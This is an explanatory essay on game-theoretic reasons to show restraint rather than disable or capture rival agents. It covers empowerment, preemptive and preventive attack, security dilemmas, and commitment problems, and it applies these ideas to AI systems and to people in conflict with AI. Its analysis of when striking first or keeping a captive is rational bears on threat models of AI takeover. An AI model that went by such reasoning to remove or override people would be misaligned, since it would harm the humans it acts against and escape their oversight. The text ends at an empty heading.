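# Strategic Reasons to Respect Other Agents' Autonomy: Pre-emption, Retaliation and Deterrence

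## What it means to remove another agent's agency

An agent that could disable, confine or take over another agent sometimes has self-interested reasons not to. The other agent may attack first out of fear, may recover and strike back later, or may have allies who punish the attacker. Philosophers and students of war have debated such reasons for centuries, mostly as they apply to rulers, states and armed individuals. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, formalized the arguments in the twentieth century, and computer scientists now apply the same tools to artificial agents. These reasons are separate from moral ones, so an agent with no moral reasons to leave others alone might still do better by restraint, though it is hard to work out when.

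### Agency and autonomy

Agency, in the strategic sense, is an agent's capacity to choose among actions that make a difference to what happens. It does not require consciousness. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, who study agents in terms of cause and effect, find the same basic features in bacteria, football teams, governments and trained computer programs. Each has more than one option, its choice has consequences, and it would choose differently if those consequences changed. In their example, Mr Jones waters his lawn because water makes the grass green, and he probably wouldn't bother if the grass did not need water. Agency comes in degrees, since a person can do far more than a thermostat, which can set only the heat. An agent can also have agency over some things and not others. When the sprinkler breaks, Mr Jones has no agency over the lawn, though he can still walk around his garden.

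The definition excludes a completely paralysed person, who may think and want exactly as before. MacDermott and colleagues accept that consequence. It sounds harsh, but it is probably right for strategic purposes, because a rival who cannot act cannot attack or retaliate.

Unlike agency, autonomy requires secure control over one's own choices, free from another's power to override them. An old example from republican political thought, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* entry, shows the difference. A well-meaning master leaves his slaves alone. They choose what to do from day to day, so they have a fair amount of agency, but he may start whipping them tomorrow if he feels like it. A slave who learns to read the master's moods will suffer less interference, but few people would call him freer for it. On the philosopher Philip Pettit's account, people are free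 only when no one has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis", so even an unused capacity makes them unfree. Some powers to override are harmless on this view. If Andrea gives Bob the keys to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return them only on a day's notice, he can refuse to return them tonight, but he answers to her for how he uses that power.

Critics, going back perhaps to William Paley in 1785, reply that this is a roundabout way of describing how safe someone is from interference. The reply has some force in a strategic setting, because an agent that cares only about expected results would weigh a whipping by its probability and consider a saintly master nearly as good as no master. But the slave has to estimate that probability from a disposition he cannot inspect, and the master would keep his power if he changed his mind. That is enough reason to keep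 the distinction, and it means that an agent whose agency is fully intact can still have much to fear.

### From narrowed options to permanent shutdown

Removal means any act that takes away another agent's agency by disabling, confining, reprogramming or destroying that agent. Restraint means leaving its agency intact when one could remove it. Agency comes in degrees, so an act can remove only part of it, and the mildest such acts hardly look like attacks.

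An agent can lose options without being forced or threatened. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) understand agency as the future availability of options that serve a person's well-being. They argue that even a truthful, well-intentioned AI adviser can reduce it by steering people's choices until they consider few options. People may still feel in control after they have lost it. Assistants can also affect people they aren't advising. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) generated simulated worlds and found that assistants serving one user eroded a bystander's agency in 27–96% of them. A victim who doesn't notice their options narrowing has no reason to resist.

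*Coercion, compulsion, force* (2026), a teaching handout on the philosopher Joel Feinberg, orders the ways of getting someone to act by how they affect that person's alternatives. A threat makes an alternative ineligible, but the victim still chooses. Heavier pressure attaches severe consequences to the alternatives. Compulsion makes them impossible, as when one person drags another across a room. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* entry, Thomas Aquinas held that someone who acts out of fear of violence still acts voluntarily, while someone dragged by force does not. So a threatened agent keeps part of its agency, and with it some ability to refuse, stall or prepare a counter-attack.

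Capture goes further, because the captor decides what the captive can do at all. Confinement is the familiar form. Reprogramming is a less familiar form that applies mainly to machines. A reprogrammed machine continues to act, perhaps very capably, but for goals that somebody else has given it. The most extreme way to remove an agent's agency is permanent shutdown or death.

The severity of a removal is separate from how long it lasts. Aquinas allowed the governor of a city to inflict irreparable punishments such as death and mutilation, but allowed the head of a household only lesser, reparable ones such as blows. A prisoner released after a year has suffered a reversible removal, and so has a computer program that its operators switch off with its memory intact and later restart. If they erase every copy, the removal is permanent. A reversible removal lets the attacker undo a mistake, but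 it also leaves in existence a victim with a grievance.

### Putting a number on agency

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, proposed a way of measuring all this in 2005. They started from the observation that sugar around a bacterium, rank in a group of chimpanzees and money in a person's bank account have something in common, namely that each gives its owner more possibilities. Their measure, empowerment, treats the link from an agent's actions to what it later senses as a communication channel, like a telephone line. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, the largest amount of information the agent could send along it:

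E = max I(A; S)

Here A is the agent's next action, or its next several actions, and S is what the agent senses afterwards. I(A; S) is the mutual information between them, the average number of bits S gives about A. The maximum is over every way the agent might select its actions, so empowerment depends on what the agent could do rather than what it is doing. If nothing the agent does affects what it senses, empowerment is zero.

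Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show, in a survey also titled *Empowerment*, that when each action has exactly one result, empowerment reduces to the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. They use a grid on which an agent can move north, east, south or west, or stay put. For example, an agent on open ground can reach five cells in one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. In a dead end it can only stay or go back the way it came, so its empowerment is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. A disabled agent has only one possible future, so its empowerment is log₂ 1, or 0 bits. Salge and colleagues treat vanishing empowerment as equivalent to the agent's death.

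An agent locked in a cell also has zero bits of empowerment one step ahead, so telling it apart from a destroyed agent requires a longer horizon. Suppose a guard locks the agent in place for three steps and then releases it onto open ground. Its empowerment is zero over one, two or three steps, but returns to 2.32 bits over four, because the agent's fourth action has an effect again. A destroyed agent's empowerment is zero at every horizon.

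Empowerment has two limits that matter for the strategic question. The first is that it measures agency but not autonomy, which needs separate treatment. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, calculate a human's empowerment given a fixed policy of the robot that shares the human's environment. If the robot's policy is to leave the human alone, the human's score is the same as if the robot had no power to interfere. By this measure, a benevolent master who leaves his slaves alone does not reduce their empowerment, even though he could interfere.

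The other limit is that empowerment rises with options nobody wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a case with four possible goals, seven switches and three steps. Under one robot policy, the human can flip any one switch, or none, at each step, but the robot blocks every goal. These eight choices at each of three steps give 9 bits. Under the other policy, the switches are frozen and the human can reach whichever goal they hold, which gives only about 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximised empowerment would choose the first policy. The paper's alternative measure of power combines the probabilities that the human would attain each goal if they pursued it. This seems closer to what a potential victim fears. The payoffs below therefore represent how well an agent's own ends fare, rather than bits.

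### Two agents that can remove each other

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) treats every other agent's actions as interference on an agent's own channel, which lowers that agent's influence over its own future even when nobody means any harm. The harsher case is when two agents, A and B, can each remove the other outright. Both decide once, at the same time, between restraint and removal. A payoff table lists what each gets from every combination of choices, with A's payoff first in each cell. The numbers are illustrative.

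Table 1: prisoner's dilemma

| | B shows restraint | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A shows restraint | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A attacks | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both agents show restraint, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one attacks, it removes the other and gets 5, perhaps because it takes over the other's resources. The removed agent gets 0. If both attack, both are damaged but survive, and each gets 1.

A best response is the action that gives an agent the highest payoff, given what the other does. If B shows restraint, A gets 3 from restraint and 5 from attack. If B attacks, A gets 0 from restraint and 1 from attack. Attack is A's best response in both cases, which makes it a dominant strategy. The same holds for B. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which each is a best response to the other. Shah and colleagues use the same concept for their agents, with empowerment as the payoff.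 The only Nash equilibrium in Table 1 is mutual attack, which leaves both agents with 1, although mutual restraint would have given them 3 each.

Restraint can't be an equilibrium in a single play of this game, because A would gain 2 by attacking even if A were certain of B's restraint and had no attack to fear. Promises don't help, because without an enforcer, as Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651, whoever performs first "has no assurance the other will perform after".

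Now change one number. Removing a restrained agent yields 2 instead of 5, and everything else stays as it was.

Table 2: assurance game

| | B shows restraint | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A shows restraint | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A attacks | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B attacks, A's best response is still to attack, which gives it 1 rather than 0. But if B shows restraint, A's best response is now restraint too, which gives it 3 rather than 2. Neither action is therefore dominant. The game has two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual attack, leaving aside any in which the agents choose at random. Both agents prefer mutual restraint, and neither wants to exploit the other. An agent attacks only if it believes that the other may attack.

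Much of the strategic case for restraint depends on what could turn the first table into the second. A penalty of 3 for removing a restrained agent would be enough, whether it comes from the victim, the victim's friends or the loss of a useful partner. Any penalty over 2 makes restraint the best response to restraint. Mutual attack remains an equilibrium, however, so an agent that expects to be attacked still has reason to attack, even though it would no longer do better by attacking a restrained agent.

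Most agents also have a future to lose. How much an agent values that future depends on its discount factor, d, a number between 0 and 1 that represents the weight it gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. An agent that expects 3 in every round values the whole series at 3 + 3d + 3d² + ..., or 3/(1 − d), which is 30 when d is 0.9 and 6 when d is 0.5. As an illustration, if an agent with d at 0.9 spends three rounds in captivity at 0 and then returns to mutual restraint, its prospects are worth about 21.9, whereas permanent removal would reduce them to nothing. Whether repeated play can hold the agents of Table 1 to restraint depends heavily on whether the victim survives to play again.

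### Three different fears

An agent that fears an imminent attack is in the situation shown in Table 2, but is unsure what its rival will do. It would rather show restraint, but restraint yields 0 if the rival strikes, so it may strike first. Removing another agent's agency is pre-emptive when the agent doing it expects to be attacked soon if it waits.

An agent can fear another's future strength even when the two trust each other completely today. B may be weak and peaceable now, with nothing to gain from an attack, but growing stronger. In a few years B's payoffs may look like those in Table 1, and B cannot easily commit now to how it will act then. A may decide to remove B's agency while it still can, which makes the removal preventive. Reassuring A about B's present intentions does little to help, because A may already trust them.

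Retaliation is harm done to an agent because it has removed, or tried to remove, another agent's agency. A captor who frees a prisoner gives him back the means to retaliate. Even a captor who is sure that the prisoner had no hostile plans before the arrest may keep him locked up for fear of revenge for the arrest itself.

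## Striking first out of fear

Two agents that would both rather live in peace can still attack each other if each expects the other to attack. Hobbes gave the best-known account of the source of that expectation in *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, the thirteenth chapter of *Leviathan*. He argued that people are roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by a secret plot or with the help of others in the same danger. Nobody is therefore safe from anybody else where no common power keeps order. Hobbes called the resulting distrust "diffidence" and thought the most reasonable response was "anticipation", which meant mastering other people by force or trickery until nobody else was strong enough to be a danger.

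Hobbes listed three causes of quarrel. Competition makes people attack for gain, diffidence for safety, and glory for reputation. In Table 1 a player could attack for gain, but in Table 2 the only reason to attack is safety.

Hobbes also noticed that some people enjoy conquest and carry it further than their security requires, which forces their neighbours to expand too. The neighbours might otherwise be happy to stay within modest bounds, but they could not survive for long by defence alone. He did not say how many conquerors it would take to have this effect.

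### How much suspicion an agent can tolerate

Suppose A thinks that B will attack with probability p. With the payoffs of Table 2, restraint gives A 3 if B also holds back and 0 if B attacks, which averages 3(1 − p). Attack gives A 2 if B holds back and 1 if B attacks, which averages 2(1 − p) + p. Restraint is at least as good when

3(1 − p) ≥ 2(1 − p) + p

which simplifies to p ≤ 1/2. So A can think an attack almost as likely as not and still do better by holding back. The limit is sensitive to what an attacker stands to win, though. As an illustration, if removing a restrained agent yields 2.5 rather than 2, the limit falls to 1/3, even though A still likes mutual restraint best.

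The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), a book that first appeared in 1960, gives a general version of this rule. An agent should hold back as long as

p / (1 − p) < (cost of attacking by mistake) / (cost of holding back by mistake)

In Table 2, attacking a peaceful B lowers A's payoff from 3 to 2, and holding back against a hostile B lowers it from 1 to 0. The ratio of these losses is 1, so the limit is again 1/2. Under this rule, reducing the harm from a surprise attack helps as much as reducing the attacker's gain. If an attack by B left A with 0.5 instead of 0, A could tolerate any p up to 2/3.

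All this takes p as given. But B is making the same calculation about A, so p depends on what B expects of A, which depends on what B thinks A expects of B.

### The burglar downstairs

In Schelling's example, a householder takes a gun downstairs at night to investigate a noise and finds a burglar who also has a gun. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think that the householder wants to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar wants to shoot, and so on without end. Each layer seems to add another motive for shooting first. Schelling wanted to know whether a small temptation on each side could really grow into a large one in this way, even when both people reason correctly.

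Rather surprisingly, he found that it doesn't, at least when both sides know the basic risks. He gave each player a fixed chance of attacking when he shouldn't, whether through irrationality, an accident or an unusual taste for war, and assumed that both players know both chances. He valued peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, suffering one at −0.5 and a simultaneous attack at 0, which again puts the limit at one half. If each player has a 20% chance of attacking irrationally, both choose to hold back and the risk stays at 20%. If one player's chance is 80%, the other attacks in self-defence, and the first player, expecting this, attacks deliberately. There is no intermediate outcome, because when the basic risk is too low to justify attacking, both players know it, and neither has to worry that the other is worried.

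Small risks can still add up when Schelling lets the players move in turn, with some chance of an irrational attack at every turn. A 5% risk per turn, for example, becomes more than 50% over 14 turns. If the total risk is over the limit, whoever has the first turn attacks at once.

The spiral returns if people act out of fear. A frightened householder is more likely to shoot. The burglar sees that the householder is afraid and becomes more afraid too, so both become more likely to shoot. A country that decides by vote can behave similarly, because more voters may favor attacking as the danger grows.

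Even fully rational agents can make each other more dangerous if they rely on fallible alarms. A warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, and its owner does nothing, or mistake a seagull for an attacking plane, and its owner launches an attack. For a given budget, reducing one error increases the other. An agent that becomes more afraid of a surprise attack will rationally accept more false alarms. That makes it more dangerous to its rival, which then has reason to do the same, and both can end up with more sensitive alarms than they would have chosen together. Schelling shows that if two agents are equally likely to attack on purpose and must have identical systems, they do best with no alarms at all, provided that a successful surprise attack is worth less to them than peace. But they would struggle to enforce such an agreement, because the danger depends on how long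 each would wait to be sure in an emergency, which an inspector can't see.

Schelling concludes that an agent can gain by visibly weakening its own ability to attack. In Table 2, suppose the prize for removal is 2.5 and both agents know that B has a 40% chance of attacking irrationally. This is above A's limit of 1/3, so A attacks. B knows that A will attack, so B attacks too, and each gets 1. If A gives up enough of its capacity for surprise to bring its own prize back down to 2, its limit rises to 1/2 and it holds back. B then has no reason to attack out of fear, though it may still attack irrationally. A gets 3 with a probability of 60% and 0 otherwise, an average of 1.8 instead of 1. Schelling compares this to two business partners who don't quite trust each other and put separate padlocks on their vault. If one of them can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

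### The security dilemma

Frightened agents more often add protection than strike first, but the protection may frighten their neighbours. The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), uses the term "security dilemma" for situations in which many of the ways a state can make itself safer make other states less safe. A householder who puts bars on his windows alarms only criminals. Britain, however, needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy of that size could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies, so it threatened other states with coasts or colonies whether Britain intended it to or not.

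Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on two variables, both influenced by geography and technology. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage. In terms of Table 2, an advantage for attack increases both the gain from striking first and the damage from being struck first, so agents can tolerate less suspicion before they strike. The second is whether preparations for defence look different from preparations for attack, which affects how much suspicion there is. If they look the same, A can't tell whether B is arming out of fear or ambition.

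Together the two variables give four situations. The most dangerous arises when attack has the advantage and preparations for attack and defence look alike, because a cautious agent then has to arm itself just as an aggressor would. If attack has the advantage but the preparations look different, a peaceful agent can show that it is peaceful, and an aggressor's build-up gives some warning. If defence has the advantage but the preparations look alike, agents still alarm each other, but waiting is less risky. The safest situation is one where defence has the advantage and anyone can recognise defensive preparations.

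Jervis thinks that fear of being exploited drives the dilemma most strongly, so he puts great weight on how much an agent would lose if it held back and its rival did not. An agent that can survive betrayal doesn't have to act on the first ambiguous sign of a threat. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could be fairly relaxed about disturbances on the Continent because it could still stop an aggressor once his intentions were clear. Austria had strong neighbours on its borders and could not wait so long, so it threatened other states' autonomy by claiming a right to interfere in their internal affairs.

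Making an agent safer doesn't always make its neighbours safer. An agent that nobody can hurt may use its safety to exploit everyone else. Jervis prefers a state that would lose little if others cheated it once but a great deal if cooperation broke down for good. The ability to retaliate after a surprise attack can put both sides in something like that position.

Even when the payoffs are fixed, agents may be suspicious for different reasons. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025) distinguishes three, using the rivalry between Athens and Sparta as an example. Mistrust is uncertainty about what the other side wants or how strong it is, such as whether Athens really meant to dominate the Peloponnese. Misperception comes from seeing the other side's actions imperfectly, as when a low-level Athenian commander acts more aggressively than his leaders wished. Misunderstanding is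 uncertainty about what the other side has seen or how much it trusts you. Athens might build ships to preserve the status quo and assume that Sparta knows this, while Sparta sees a threat. The distinction matters because better alarms may reduce misperception but do nothing to resolve uncertainty about the other side's aims.

### How a few aggressors can frighten everyone

Schelling's calculating players escape the spiral partly because they know the basic risks. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) study players who each know only their own preferences. Their model is about arming, but they suggest it can also describe a decision to attack if the advantage of striking first is small.

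Two players decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, both get 0. Building costs a player c, which is his private information and varies from one type of player to another. The cost may be psychological as well as financial, so a low c can simply mean that a leader enjoys having weapons. A player who builds alone gains μ from being ahead, so he ends up with μ − c. A player who stays unarmed while the other builds loses d, which is larger than any possible c. If a player thinks the other will build with probability p, he does at least as well by building when

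c ≤ (1 − p)μ + pd

Players whose c is below μ are committed aggressors, who build regardless of what the other player does. If μ is small, there are very few of them. Everyone else prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome.

The escalation starts with players who would not build against a peaceful opponent but would build if there were even a small chance of meeting an aggressor. Once they build, the chance of meeting an armed opponent rises, which leads players with slightly higher costs to build too, and so on. Suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with μ at 0.05 and d at 1.2. The committed aggressors are then 5% of the population. Against a 5% risk, any player with a cost below about 0.11 should build, which brings the share who build to 11%. Against that risk the share rises to 17%, then 25%, then 34%, and it reaches 100% at the tenth step. The players don't need to go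 through these steps in real time, because they can work out the end result and build at once.

Baliga and Sjöström derive the exact condition under which even a tiny share of aggressors has this effect. Let F(c) be the proportion of players whose cost is c or less. The spread reaches the whole population for any μ above zero if

F(c)d ≥ c for every possible c

They call this the multiplier condition. Roughly, it requires enough low-cost players at every point along the cost scale to frighten those just above them. An even spread of costs always satisfies this condition, but a gap in the costs can violate it. Suppose 5% of players are committed aggressors and almost everyone else has a cost above 0.5. A 5% risk justifies building only for players with costs below about 0.11. Almost none of the other players have costs that low, so fear stops spreading almost immediately.

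This helps settle an old disagreement about whether spirals require irrational people. Baliga and Sjöström recount that Jervis blamed irrationality because he thought people who understood the spiral could avoid it. Baliga and Sjöström's model shows that understanding isn't always enough. Still, an arms race between rational players is inevitable only when they are quite unsure about each other, and the spread could not occur if one player's preferences were common knowledge.

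### When talking stops the spread

It is not obvious that talk could help. Players can make or break a promise not to build without penalty, and every player, aggressor or not, wants the other to stay unarmed. They would all seem to have reason to call themselves peaceful, and if they all did, nobody would learn anything. Baliga and Sjöström prove that, under the multiplier condition, an arms race would still be certain if players with low costs admitted that they were hawks and the rest called themselves doves.

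In their solution, each player says either "Dove" or "Hawk" before deciding whether to build weapons. Peaceful players say "Dove", and so do the most aggressive, who hope to catch a peaceful opponent unarmed. Only the players in between, who are fairly tough but not committed to building, say "Hawk". If both say "Hawk", neither builds, because each now knows that the other is not a committed aggressor. If one says "Hawk" and the other says "Dove", both build. If both say "Dove", the most aggressive players build and the peaceful ones don't.

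A fairly tough player is willing to say "Hawk" because he cares most about matching what the other player does, and after saying it he knows what to expect. His honesty also protects the peaceful players. Once the fairly tough players have identified themselves, the remaining population has a gap between the very aggressive and the peaceful, and fear can't spread across it. If costs are still evenly spread and d is still 1.2, but only one player in a thousand is a committed aggressor, everyone builds when players can't talk, whereas two players who can talk refrain from building about 85% of the time.

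This sometimes harms peaceful players, when the "Dove" they face turns out to be an aggressor. Baliga and Sjöström treat Hitler as an aggressor of this type, since he signed a naval agreement with Britain in 1935 that he did not intend to respect. Players may also ignore each other's messages, in which case talk changes nothing. Communication does not fix faulty alarms either, since both sides can be sincere and still mistake a seagull for a plane. Nor does it help if striking first is so profitable that a player would attack an opponent he knew to be peaceful. In that case, shown in Table 1, the problem is temptation and the remedy has to be deterrence.

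### Fear and greed in the laboratory

Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, used a game to test whether people strike first when they have nothing to gain but safety. Two strangers each see a red button on a screen and play only once. If neither presses before time runs out, both receive the highest possible payoff. A player who presses loses a little, makes the opponent lose more and takes away the opponent's ability to press. According to Hey Sigmund's *What Lies Beneath*, a popular account of the study, each player received 1,500 points if neither pressed, while a press took 100 points from the player who pressed and 1,000 from the opponent.

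Greed can't explain an attack in this game, because even a successful attacker ends up with less than he would have had under peace. Many participants still attacked. According to Hey Sigmund's account, most did when they thought their opponent could attack.

*The Preemptive Strike Game*, Simunovic's thesis on the same research, describes staying passive as clearly the better choice because neither player has a reasonable expectation of attack. This seems a little unfair to the participants who attacked. A player who presses first keeps 1,400 points, while a player who waits gets 1,500 if the opponent holds back and 500 if the opponent presses. Waiting is better on average only if the chance of attack is below 10%. If half of all opponents were ready to press, waiting would earn an average of 1,000 points. An attack therefore need not be a sign of panic, and the game can't easily distinguish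 Schelling's nervous householder from a calculating one who distrusts strangers.

Spite is harder to rule out than greed, since an attacker who enjoys hurting people, or just likes to finish ahead, might willingly give up 100 points to do it. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) tested this with 176 participants and found that fear promoted attacks but spite did not. To test whether people were more inclined to attack outsiders, the researchers sorted participants into minimal groups, which have no history or real importance. Participants attacked members of their own group and the other group at the same rate, as Simunovic and colleagues had also found in 2013. An opponent's ability to do harm apparently mattered more than group membership, although groups with a real history of conflict might well behave differently.

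The game that comes closest to removal is in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014). Two players build up earnings over many rounds, and in any round one can deactivate the other. The victim loses everything earned so far, can expect much lower payoffs from then on, and can no longer deactivate the attacker. Abbink and de Haan ran four versions to separate spite, fear of spite and trust. They found no "pure nastiness" but a strong fear of it. Players guarded against a kind of opponent who seems to have been very rare, as in Baliga and Sjöström's model. Mutual trust considerably reduced hostility.

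Later experiments varied the danger directly. In *Preemptive Strikes*, which used the red-button game with real incentives, a higher risk of attack led to more strikes, and in one study part of the effect came from players feeling less hope. Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016), in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, cite earlier evidence that belonging to a group brings out greed and facing one brings out fear. However, in the first of three group experiments by Song (2023), in *Preemptive Strikes or not*, a potential threat made participants intensely afraid and hopeful but did not change how they behaved. Participants tended to strike first only in the later experiments, where the groups had punishment or a leader.

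## Shifts in power and the fear of revenge

An agent may attack because it correctly expects its rival to become stronger soon. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains how this can happen even when both sides understand each other perfectly and would like to avoid the costs of fighting. Better alarms and honest talk can calm agents that misjudge each other, but they don't remove this motive for attacking.

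He starts from the premise that fighting destroys things. Whatever two sides expect to hold after a fight, they could agree on a similar division beforehand and avoid the destruction, so there is always some bargain that both prefer to fighting. An explanation of why they fight therefore has to identify what stops them from making that bargain, and one side's fear of the other's growth isn't enough. In a preventive attack, the obstacle is a commitment problem, meaning that the growing side can't bind itself to keep its word once it has grown.

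### A promise that the rising agent cannot keep

Suppose A and B share a pie of size 1 in every round. With a discount factor of 0.9, the series of pies is worth 10. Either agent can start a fight, which lowers each agent's payoff by 1 and permanently removes the loser, so the winner gets all the pies. A would win today with probability 0.7, but B is growing stronger, and from the next round on A's chance is only 0.3.

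If A fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6, and B can expect 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2. The fight wastes 2 in total. B could instead offer A 0.7 of every pie forever. A would then get 7 and B would get 3, each 1 more than from fighting.

The offer falls apart in the next round. B could by then get 6 from a fight, so it has no reason to settle for 3. A could get only 2, so it will put up with any division that leaves it 2. The most A can hope for from peace is all of today's pie, followed by 2 from the next round on:

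1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8

A does much better by attacking now. B has done nothing wrong and badly wants to avoid the fight, but its assurances don't help. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that the rising side would like to give a guarantee and the declining side would like to accept it, but both know it will be worthless once the rising side is dominant. B can't fully compensate A in advance either, because it can hand over only one pie this round. Even then, B would have to leave A about 5.6 of the 10 in each later round to match the 6 that A could win by fighting, and by that time B could take 6 by force.

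The decline doesn't have to be as steep as this. If A's later chance of winning is q, peace is good enough for A when

1 + 0.9(10q − 1) ≥ 6

which requires q to stay above about 0.66. A fall from 0.7 to 0.65 in a single round would already be too much. In general, Fearon finds that the declining agent attacks when

d·p₂ − p₁ > c(1 − d)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising agent's chances of winning now and later, c is the declining agent's cost of fighting and d is the discount factor. In the example the left side is 0.33 and the right side is 0.01.

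This calculation assumes that B will later give A only the least A would accept. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) works out when fighting is unavoidable even if B is as generous as it can credibly be. B will never accept less than the 6 it could win for itself, but it might leave A the other 4. Peace would then be worth 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 to A, still less than the 6 A could get by attacking now. If B leaves A as much as it credibly can, A's later chance could fall to about 0.46 before an attack became certain.

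Powell's condition compares the speed of the shift with what the two sides save by staying at peace:

d·R₂ − R₁ > V − (R₁ + D₁)

The rising agent could get R₁ by fighting now or R₂ by fighting in the next round. The declining agent could get D₁ by fighting now, and V is the total value to be divided. Here the shift is 0.9 × 6 − 2 = 3.4, and the saving is 10 − 8 = 2. The shift is larger, so no promise that B could keep would satisfy A.

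Larger losses from war keep the peace here only if A, the declining agent, can expect a share of what peace saves. If the loss from fighting doubled to 2 for each side, A could get 5 by attacking. A generous B could now offer A a peace worth 5.5, which would be enough to prevent the attack. But if B drove the hardest bargain it could, peace would leave A with only 1.9, because the larger loss also weakens A's threat to fight later.

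Fearon notes that A also has a commitment problem. If A could commit to fighting next round rather than giving in to larger demands, it would lose less bargaining power, and he concludes that a preventive attack would then be unnecessary. With these numbers, however, A would still attack now, because B would rather fight for its 6 than leave A more than 4.

Fearon stresses that A attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept when B is stronger, not because it expects B to attack later. In his example, if Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would have controlled enough oil to have great bargaining leverage over the United States, which relied on that oil. Iraq would have had this leverage even though it would not have invaded the United States. An agent can therefore lose its agency to a neighbour that only foresees worse terms, which makes preventive removal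 harder to avert than an attack made in panic.

More information can even make war more likely. Powell describes how Britain was very unsure of Hitler's aims for much of the 1930s and kept making concessions in the hope of satisfying him. After he occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, the British government grew more confident that it faced an opponent it was unwilling to satisfy, and war followed.

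### Slow and sudden shifts

The same total decline can be harmless if it is slow. Suppose A's chance of winning still falls from 0.7 to 0.3, but by 0.04 a round over ten rounds. A can get 6 by fighting in the first round. If it waits, its chance of winning falls to 0.66 and fighting next round is worth 5.6, so peace can be worth as much as 1 + 0.9 × 5.6 = 6.04, just enough for A to hold back. Holding back gets easier in each later round, because A has less to gain from a fight. But B must let A have nearly the whole pie in the early rounds.

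Something similar holds when agents bargain over the sources of power themselves. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. According to Fearon, the Finns were reluctant largely because they believed he would use the islands to press them for more, and a costly war followed. Each concession of this kind weakens whoever makes it, and so can lead to further demands. But Powell reports that Fearon later proved that the two sides never fight if each concession changes the odds of victory only slightly, however far the concessions go in the end.

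A concession is dangerous when it changes the odds of winning all at once, as giving up a mountain pass or a river crossing can. Powell adds that when fighting destroys a fixed share f of what is at stake, a fight is certain only if the probability of winning jumps by at least f/(1 − f). If fighting destroys a fifth of what is at stake, for instance, the jump must be at least 0.25.

A rising agent can therefore protect itself by limiting its growth or sharing the sources of that growth. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" as an example. States that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make matching gains, and sometimes did, which reduced the rivals' incentive to attack.

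It is less clear how often preventive fears start wars. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, but Fearon's own reading of 1914 is more cautious. German leaders feared Russia's growing military power. Even without attacking, a stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans and endangered Austria-Hungary's stability. A Russian promise not to do so would have been so plainly unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing. But the Germans also seem to have hoped that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia without a war. The preventive motive made them more willing to risk war, but the war probably had other necessary causes too.

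Preventive removal can also be tempting when power isn't shifting, because guarding against a rival is expensive. Powell points out that a state may prefer fighting once to paying for deterrence for ever. In the example, suppose A's chance of winning stays at 0.7 but A must spend 0.3 a round on guards for as long as B exists. B would fight rather than concede more than 0.8 of each pie. After paying the guards, A would have at most 0.5 a round, or 5 altogether, which is less than the 6 it could get by fighting.

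Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the same account of power shifts to people and AI systems.

### A captor who is afraid to let go

An agent that holds another captive controls whether power shifts, because releasing the captive would suddenly make it stronger. The captive may promise to leave its captor alone, but, like B's promise, this one would have to be kept when the captor could no longer enforce it. Even if the freed agent does not want revenge, it may attack to prevent a second capture, because it now knows that its former captor is able and willing to remove it.

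As an illustration, suppose that continued control gives the captor 2 per round, after the cost of guards and the loss of a possible partner. Release gives it 3 per round if the freed agent shows restraint and 0 if the freed agent retaliates. If the chance of retaliation is r, release pays when

3(1 − r) ≥ 2

so r must be no more than 1/3. Above that limit the captor holds on, although both would be better off if the captive went free and kept its word.

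This problem may get worse over time. Suppose the chance of retaliation is 20% at the moment of capture and rises by 5 percentage points with every round of captivity. Release is worth 2.4 at first and 2.1 after two rounds. After three rounds, the chance of retaliation is 35%, release is worth 1.95, and the captor no longer dares to release the captive. Each further round adds to the captive's grievance and makes release riskier, so the captor keeps control. A captor that is only slightly too slow to admit the capture was a mistake may therefore continue it even after fully understanding the mistake.

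The trap depends on the captive's resentment growing faster than its strength declines. A captive may become safer to release if it grows old or loses its followers, and it certainly does if it forgives. The logic of the game does not determine which of these happens.

### Rulers who dare not leave office

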